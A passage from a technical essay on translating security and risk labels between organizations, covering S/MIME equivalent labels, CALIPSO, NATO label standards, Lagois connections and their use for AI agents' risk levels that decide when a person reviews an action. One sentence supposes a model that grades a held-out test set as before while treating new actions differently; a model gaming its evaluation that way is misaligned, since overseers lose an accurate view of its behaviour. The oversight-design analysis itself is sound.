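In Hoffman's example, the Acme Company and the Widget Corporation agree that "Acme private" is equivalent to "Widget sensitive". Suppose an Acme engineer emails a design to a buyer at Widget and labels it "Acme private". Widget's mail gateway adds its own signature to the message. It has to copy Acme's label into the part it signs, and it attaches "Widget sensitive" as an equivalent. The buyer's mail program verifies the signature on Acme's label and then follows these rules:

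| Does the program know Acme's policy? | State of the equivalent label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | any | applies "Acme private" and ignores the equivalent |
| no | valid signature from Widget's gateway, which Widget trusts to translate | may apply "Widget sensitive" |
| no | invalid signature | should stop with an error |
| no | valid signature from someone Widget doesn't trust to translate | should stop with an error |
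| no | none attached, or the program doesn't support equivalents | should stop with an error |

Under the first rule, a program that knew Acme's policy would still apply "Acme private" even if the gateway had attached "Widget public" by mistake. A program without that policy would accept the wrong label, because a valid signature shows who made a translation but not whether it is right. Widget therefore has to choose its translators carefully, and the standard leaves that choice to each organization.

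Refusal can also block people who are meant to see a message. Both firms want the buyer to see the design, but the buyer gets an error until someone installs Acme's policy or appoints a translator. Under the standard, the program only "should" stop, and each organization can decide whether to show messages with unknown policies. A firm tired of the errors could choose to show all such messages, and the labels would then no longer protect them.

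### Objections to equivalent labels

Before the idea became part of the standard, Hoffman defended it in an email of May 28, 1998 (ietf-smime's *RE*, 1998), answering eight objections from Jim Schaad, another participant in the mailing list. One objection was that nothing would "prevent random originators from including this attribute". An outsider could forward a stolen design with "Widget public" attached, and a carelessly written program would let anyone at Widget read it.

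Hoffman agreed that anyone could attach a translation, but replied that the recipient decides whether to use it. He proposed requiring that the signature be valid and that the recipient trust the signer. His draft also said that a program "SHOULD" ignore the translations if it understood the original label. Schaad had pointed out that a program with both policies installed wouldn't know which one to apply. The published standard changed "SHOULD" to "MUST", so such a program has to use the original label.

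Schaad also objected that a translation stays in the message after the mapping behind it changes. Hoffman replied that this didn't matter, since any label goes out of date if its policy changes before the message arrives. That is true, but a translation can go out of date in more ways because it depends on two policies and the agreement between them. If Widget ended its agreement with Acme, old messages would still contain "Widget sensitive" with a valid signature.

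Another objection concerned messages that pass through several organizations, each adding its own equivalents. Hoffman saw no conflict, because a recipient who trusts both translators can use either translation. Under the final rules, the program should use the first valid set of equivalents that includes a policy it wants. If two trusted gateways translated "Acme private" differently, who saw the design could depend on which translation the program read first.

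Equivalent labels later spread from email to chat. The XMPP Standards Foundation's *Security Labels in XMPP* lets a chat message have one main label and any number of equivalents.

### A registry of formats

A policy identifier helps only if the receiver can find it in the label, and label formats differ. Quigley and colleagues dealt with this problem for the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers open files stored on other machines. Attempts to agree on one label format had failed because operating systems control access so differently. A format with a field for every system's needs would have left many fields blank or ignored.

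A public registry gives each label format a number. CIPSO is 256, for example, and CALIPSO is 257. To register a format, its designers must publish a document that explains each part of the label, which an expert reviews. If they later change the format, they should request a new number, and the registry marks the old one as obsolete.

A receiver can tell from the number 257 which part of a label is the domain and which is the level, but not what level 5 means in that domain. Quigley and colleagues deliberately left such policies to each organization so that a department could adjust its own rules without outside permission.

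A format that seems to have a fixed list of levels can also contain local meanings. IPSO, an older format in the registry, has a value called "Reserved 2", which some places use for "Restricted", a level between Unclassified and Confidential. An outsider couldn't work that out from the name.

### The same domain with different policies

While CALIPSO was still a draft, people discussing labels for NFS found a gap in it. Two computers can easily confirm that they use the same domain number, but they can't tell from the number whether each level in the domain means the same thing on both.

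If a domain's owner moved SECRET from level 40 to 50 and gave 40 to CONFIDENTIAL, a receiver with the new table would read a SECRET file from a sender with the old table as CONFIDENTIAL. The label would still pass every check, because the receiver recognizes the domain and 40 is a valid level in it.

One suggestion in that discussion was a common machine-readable format for policies, with a web-style address for each policy that included its version. Computers would exchange the domain number and the address to check whether they had the same policy. New versions could add values or retire old ones. CALIPSO's final label has no version field, and CAEP's namespace field for login assurance has the same weakness.

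A domain's owner could work around this by taking a new domain number for each revised policy. CALIPSO makes this practical because it requires every computer to support at least two domains at once. StJohns and colleagues included this requirement after experience showed that a network limited to one domain can't move to a new number without losing traffic or temporarily shutting down.

### NATO's current labels

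STANAG 4774 is NATO's standard for electronic confidentiality labels. Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, reports that NATO is moving toward making the standard mandatory. Its example label comes from the June 2025 run of CWIX, a multinational trial of military systems. The label identifies its policy by the name CWIX25 and a globally unique number. It also gives the classification SECRET, permission to release the message to Australia, a creation date and a review date in 2034. The 2026 trial has its own policy file, CWIX26, so the name also shows the policy's edition.

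Isode's *Security Policy, Security Label and Security Clearance* explains how a receiver uses such a file, which an authority typically signs. The receiver reads the label to identify the policy, then checks that the policy allows the label's combination of classification and categories. The policy also determines how to read a list. If a label lists Australia and New Zealand under a "permissive" category, a reader needs at least one of those countries in their clearance, but if the category is "restrictive", they need both.

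NATO's companion standard, STANAG 4778, specifies how to attach labels to data. It allows several labels on the same data and different labels on different parts, such as the paragraphs of a report. Since each label identifies its policy, a receiver can tell which definitions apply to each one.

Isode's own software takes its translations from the policy file, not from the message. The file can declare that another policy is equivalent, which lets the software check a label from one policy against a person's clearance under the other. The authority that signs the file therefore controls the translations, and an outsider can't add one by attaching it to a message. Correcting the file also changes how receivers read older messages, which largely answers Schaad's objection about outdated mappings. But a receiver that still has the old file will keep using the old translation.

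At the border between two networks, Isode's products can convert a label to the other network's policy before a separate device, called a guard, checks it. In Isode's setup for military mail, the guard lets a message through only if its label exactly matches one on an approved list. The guard doesn't have to rank levels, and it blocks any message with an unlisted label, even one marked UNCLASSIFIED.

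## Rules for translating one scale of levels into another

A gateway can apply a translation table automatically, but someone has to decide which level becomes which. In *Only Connect, Securely*, Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019) worked out conditions for such a table when labels travel in both directions. They consider two organizations that have different security levels and want to exchange information without merging their scales or showing each other every level.

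### Levels that don't form a single line

Low, medium and high form a chain, in which one of any two levels is always higher. Network labels with compartments don't form a chain, because neither SECRET research nor SECRET finance outranks the other. These two labels still have a lowest label that covers both (SECRET with both compartments) and a highest label that both cover (SECRET with no compartments). A lattice is a set of levels in which every pair has such a lowest and highest label. Every chain is also a lattice.

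Bhardwaj and Prasad build on a 1976 model by Dorothy Denning, which uses lattices to control where information may go. Information may move only to the same level or a higher one. When a program combines data from two sources, the result gets the lowest level that covers both. In a chain, this is the higher of the two levels, as in the Model Context Protocol proposal for sessions.

Two organizations that each follow this model can still leak information once they connect. In Bhardwaj and Prasad's example, a college belongs to a university. The two faculties agree to share course material, and the university's dean of colleges and the college's dean of students agree to share grade sheets. The university allows material to pass from its faculty to its dean of colleges. A document can therefore pass through the university from the college's faculty to the college's dean of students, although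 the college's own rules forbid this.

### Conditions for a two-way mapping

Let α be the table that translates A's levels into B's, and γ the table that translates B's levels back into A's. Both tables must preserve order, so that a higher level never gets a lower translation than a lower level does. That is enough if labels only ever travel one way. If they can return, Bhardwaj and Prasad want the two tables to form a Lagois connection, a structure that Schröder, Strecker and Melton (1994) introduced in *Lagois connections*. It has four conditions:

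a ≤ γ(α(a)) for every level a on A's scale

b ≤ α(γ(b)) for every level b on B's scale

α(γ(α(a))) = α(a) for every level a on A's scale

γ(α(γ(b))) = γ(b) for every level b on B's scale

The two inequalities mean that no level falls on a round trip. Without them, A's secret report could come back from B with a label that lets more of A's staff read it.

The two equations mean that translating a level back and forth doesn't keep changing it. If A's "medium" becomes a 3 at B, then translating that 3 into A's scale and back must give a 3 again. Without this rule, a label could rise a step with every exchange until it reached the top level and hardly anyone was allowed to read the document.

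### Three mappings between three levels and four

Suppose A uses low, medium and high, and B uses 1 to 4, with 4 as the most serious.

| | Matching by position | Rounding up both ways | Rounding up only from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's low, medium, high become | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| B's 1, 2, 3, 4 become | low, medium, medium, high | low, medium, high, high | low, low, medium, high |
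| A's levels after a round trip | low, medium, **medium** | medium, high, high | low, medium, high |
| B's levels after a round trip | 1, 2, **2**, **3** | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 4 |

Matching by position lowers the levels in bold. A sends a task marked "high", B records it as a 3, and B hands it back as "medium". If A asks a person only about tasks marked "high", it will now skip that check, although nobody has judged the task to be safer. Changing the return table can't stop levels from being lowered, because B's 4 has to become some level on A's scale, and even A's "high" translates back to only 3.

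Rounding up in both directions never lowers a level, so it satisfies the two inequalities. But a task rated low becomes a 2, returns as medium, goes out again as a 3 and returns as high. After two round trips, a person has to review a task that A originally considered harmless.

Rounding up only when translating from A to B meets every condition. A round trip leaves all of A's levels unchanged, while B's level 1 rises to 2 on the first round trip and then stays there. B can no longer distinguish its two lowest levels for tasks that have passed through A, which is a small loss if both levels allow an agent to proceed.

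*Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) shows how to calculate this return table. The method matches each level on B's scale to the lowest level at or above it that appears in A's outgoing table, then returns the highest of A's levels that translates to that match. B's 1 isn't in the outgoing table, so it matches to 2. Only A's "low" translates to 2, so B's 1 returns as "low". Each table in a Lagois connection determines the other, so the organizations can't negotiate the two directions separately.

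Programmers more often relate two ordered sets with a Galois connection ("Lagois" is an anagram of "Galois"). It requires that α(a) ≤ b exactly when a ≤ γ(b). Suppose α translates A's low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 3, and γ translates B's 1, 2, 3 and 4 to low, medium, high and high. These translations form a Galois connection, but B's 4 still becomes high in A and returns to B as 3.

### What the proof covers

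Bhardwaj and Prasad prove that a Lagois connection preserves non-interference. This means that if the connected systems run twice with the same public data but different secrets, someone who can see only the public data gets the same results both times, so the results reveal nothing about the secrets.

The proof assumes that each organization handles its own data securely. Data may pass between organizations only through variables reserved for that purpose, and each transfer must finish in one uninterrupted step. The model also leaves out transfers that depend on a condition. If a program sends a message only when a patient is ill, sending it reveals the diagnosis, whatever the message's label. AI agents constantly decide what to send based on what they have read, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

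In *Formalisation and Extension of Lagois Connections for Secure Information Flow*, Ståhl, Gondelman and colleagues (2026) checked the theory with Rocq, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They confirmed all the results in the 2019 paper and filled in a few cases missing from its main proof.

### Chains and loops

Work often passes through more than two systems, and a system with few levels can distort the labels that pass through it. Suppose A and B communicate through a ticketing system that has only "routine" and "urgent". A's "low" becomes "routine", while its "medium" and "high" both become "urgent". For B, "routine" then becomes a 2 and "urgent" becomes a 4. With suitable return tables, both links are Lagois connections, but A's "medium" reaches B as a 4 instead of the 3 it would have been under the direct table.

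This is an example of label creep, in which labels become stricter than they need to be. Ståhl and colleagues would let A and B connect directly and bypass the system in the middle. But an extra link can create a loop, and a loop can lower a level even if every pair of tables is valid. Their counterexample works the same way with risk levels. Suppose A has low, medium and high, while C and D each have only routine and urgent:

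| Connection | Outward translation | Return translation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | low and medium → routine, high → urgent | routine → medium, urgent → high |
| C and D | same words | same words |
| A and D | low → routine, medium and high → urgent | routine → low, urgent → high |

A medium task from A becomes routine at C, stays routine at D and comes back to A as low. If C had returned it directly, it would have come back as medium. The level drops because A's agreement with C counts "medium" as routine, while its agreement with D places "medium" above routine.

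Ståhl and colleagues prove that a network without loops never lowers a level in this way. A network with loops is also safe if every direct route between two systems gives the same translation. Otherwise, someone has to check the loops. That may be practical for a few organizations with fixed connections, but it would be difficult for agents that choose new tools as they work, since perhaps no one knows the whole network. System A can protect itself more simply by keeping its original label attached to the task and using that label when the task returns.

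### Valid tables that give the wrong answer

For scales of three and four levels, exactly ten pairs of tables meet all the conditions. One pair translates every level to the top of the other scale. Bhardwaj and Prasad note that this is always possible but not very useful, because hardly anyone could read the shared information. If the levels describe risk, this translation would require a person to review everything.

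Only three of the ten pairs keep A's levels distinct. Low, medium and high can become 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4. "Medium" can therefore be 2 or 3, and the order of the levels gives no reason to prefer either. If B asks a person about tasks at level 3 and above, someone sees A's medium tasks only if "medium" becomes 3.

The refund example shows that preserving the order of levels does not ensure that a translation conveys the right risk. The two agents' word-for-word mapping is a Lagois connection, since every level comes back unchanged after a round trip between them, yet it allowed the $40,000 batch to go through without review.

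Two systems can agree almost completely on which cases are worse and still need different cut-points. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems recognize unsafe actions and plans in physical settings, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 score the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The benchmark averages the two scores and starts a new level at 4, 7 and 8.5. If one model had scored every hazard half a point higher, the correlation would have been the same. But a hazard it scored 6.8 would have scored 7.3, and a system using that model alone would have called it "high" instead of "moderate".

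*CAPSafe* also compared its levels with human judgment on 30 pairs of hazards from different levels. People agreed about which hazard was worse in 28 of them. This supports the order of the levels, but it doesn't show that "high" should begin at 7.

### Sixty actions rated on both scales

The two organizations can choose between 2 and 3 for "medium" by rating the same actions separately and comparing the results. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tested a similar approach with words for probability. Participants in three studies judged the chances of events in both words and numbers. The researchers tried several ways of converting a forecaster's words into the decision maker's own, and conversion significantly reduced communication errors in every case they studied. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for risk levels, because the participants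 were people and the words described only probability.

Suppose A and B collect 60 actions that A has marked "medium", and B rates them by its own rules without seeing A's label:

| B's own rating | Actions | If medium becomes 2 | If medium becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | proceeds, correctly | asks a person needlessly |
| 3 | 12 | skips a needed review | asks a person, correctly |
| 4 | 8 | skips a needed review | asks a person, correctly |

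Translating medium to 2 skips 20 needed reviews, while translating it to 3 adds 40 needless ones. A majority vote would favor 2, since B gave that rating to two-thirds of the actions. But the two mistakes don't cost the same:

cost of translating medium to 2 = 20 × cost of a missed review

cost of translating medium to 3 = 40 × cost of a needless review

Translating to 3 is therefore better if a missed review costs more than twice as much as a needless one. If a needless review uses $5 of someone's time, the 40 needless reviews cost $200, and the two choices break even when a missed review costs $10 on average. Many companies would choose 3 on those terms, but a company whose agents make thousands of small, reversible changes might reasonably choose 2.

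The same reasoning works for any sample. If s is the share of medium actions that need review, translating to the reviewed level is better when:

cost of a missed review ÷ cost of a needless review > (1 − s) ÷ s

Both costs are harder to estimate than they look. Skipping a review does harm only if the reviewer would have stopped the mistake, and in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If B's reviewers refused the same share, skipping the review of a $1,000 mistake would cost $136 on average. The 40 extra requests take up reviewers' time and could also do harm through approval fatigue.

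The table also assumes that B treats levels 3 and 4 alike. If B refuses level 4 actions, translating medium to 3 still rates eight of the 60 actions too low, so a person could approve them when B's rules would have blocked them. Translating medium to 4 would block those eight, but it would also block the other 52, which B should have allowed or sent to a person.

### How much a sample can show

With 20 of 60 actions needing review, the best estimate of the share is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 46%. The break-even ratio could therefore be from about 1.2 to 3.4. A company that considers a missed review ten times as bad as a needless one can choose level 3 with some confidence, but one that considers it twice as bad needs a larger sample.

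The calculation treats B's ratings as correct, although careful raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Automated raters have similar trouble with neighboring levels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) tested models that grade the safety of text and images on five levels. The largest chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time, so it was off by exactly one level in about a quarter of cases. One-level errors matter most at the boundary between B's levels 2 and 3. Having two people rate each action separately would at least show how many of the 60 are in doubt.

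The sample also has to resemble the work that B will receive. If all 60 actions were refunds, the result might not apply to account deletions, even if A calls both "medium".

Rare disasters are the hardest losses to capture in a sample. Suppose one medium action in 1,000 would cause a $50,000 loss that a reviewer would have prevented. A random sample of 60 medium actions has about a 94% chance of containing no such action. These losses would still average $50 per medium action, compared with about $3.33 for the needless reviews in the example. A company that relied on the sample alone could choose 2 because every missed review in the sample looked trivial.

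Collecting more ordinary actions is an inefficient way to find such cases, since 1,000 actions would contain only one on average. The organizations can instead write some severe cases and see what level A gives them. They shouldn't count these cases when they estimate s, because that would exaggerate how common severe actions are. But if A rates the deletion of an only backup "medium", B could require a person for every deletion of that kind, whatever level A gives it.

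### After a model update

A table based on samples describes the two systems as they were when sampled. Suppose A's developer updates its model, and the new version marks 20 of the 40 mildest actions "low" instead of "medium". This may improve A, but "medium" now covers 40 of the original actions, and 20 of them need review under B's rules. The share needing review has risen from a third to a half, and the break-even ratio has fallen from 2 to 1. If B had translated "medium" to 2 because it considered a missed review 1.5 times as bad as a needless one, it should now translate "medium" to 3.

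Bhardwaj and Prasad's 2020 paper explains how to repair a connection after one organization changes its levels. An organization can often add a level without consulting the other, as long as the matched levels and their order stay the same. In their example, the college adds teaching assistants and student mentors and the university adds department heads, all without renegotiating. An organization that removes a level can move its information to a higher level, but may then need a new agreement.

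These methods don't detect the update in A's model. A still has low, medium and high in the same order, so both tables still pass every condition, even though A now applies those levels to different actions. A scale identifier that included the model version would alert B to the update, but B would still need new ratings to decide whether to change its table.

Keeping a fixed set of test actions would make this less work. A could grade the set again after each update and tell B which levels had changed. The set should stay out of the model's training data, or A might grade those actions as before while treating new ones differently. B also has to repeat the exercise when its own model or rules change. Ståhl and colleagues leave to future work the case where policies change while the systems are running.

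### Sending the facts instead of a level

A can avoid much of this by sending B the facts behind its rating, such as how much money is involved, whether the action is reversible, what data it uses and how many people it affects. B then applies its own definitions to those facts.

Facts are especially useful when the two systems' levels don't match well. In the refund example, A's "low" covers losses up to $10,000, while B's "high" starts above $5,000. A table that never understated the risk would have to translate all three of A's labels to "high", so B would ask a person about a $50 refund. If B also received the amount, it could let the $50 refund through and stop the $40,000 batch.

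That cautious table can also raise a task's level when A returns the task to B. B's "low" covers only losses below $100, so it can safely become A's "low". But if A later returns the task, A's "low" becomes B's "high", because A's "low" also covers larger losses. Both translations are correct, but the round trip changes the level, so the pair fails one of the two equations in a Lagois connection. Sending the amount with the label avoids the problem, since B can then grade the task again from the amount.

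Sending facts instead of levels also has drawbacks. The two systems still have to agree on what each fact means, and the facts may reveal details that a level would have kept private. For example, if A thinks that a document probably contains private data and sends B the passages that suggest this, B receives the data that A was trying to protect.

A's level can still be useful when sent alongside the facts, because it may reflect something that no field covers. B could rate the facts itself and refer the case to a person when its rating and A's translated level fall on different sides of its review threshold. This would create some needless reviews, but it would also show the organizations where their translation table is wrong.

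### From confidentiality to risk

Bhardwaj and Prasad's theorem is about keeping secrets, and only part of it carries over to risk levels. The rule that no level falls on a round trip depends only on order, so it works for any two scales. But in their model, a label that is too high may be inconvenient but never leaks anything, whereas a risk level that is too high can cause approval fatigue, which can make people miss dangers.

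Risk levels can also fall for good reasons. If B removes the customers' names from a file or reduces a refund from $40,000 to $400, the task may correctly return to A with a lower level. The round-trip conditions apply only when the systems translate a label without changing the task. If B changes the task, someone has to rate it again.

A larger difficulty is that the two scales may measure different things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety engineers describe risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks it surveyed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A receiver can't assume that another agent's risk levels are better founded than those in benchmarks, though they could be.

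No table can translate probability into severity, as the two forum posts in the content-filter example show. To catch the possible bomb threat, a table would have to translate low probability into high severity. Because the table must preserve order, it would also have to translate high probability into high severity. The insult would then go to a moderator, along with every other post that received a rating.

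A sample rated by both A and B can reveal such a mismatch. If B's ratings are spread about the same way across its four levels whether A's rating is low, medium or high, then A's level gives B almost no information about what B measures. The organizations should then send probability and severity as separate values, because a larger sample would only confirm that the table doesn't work.
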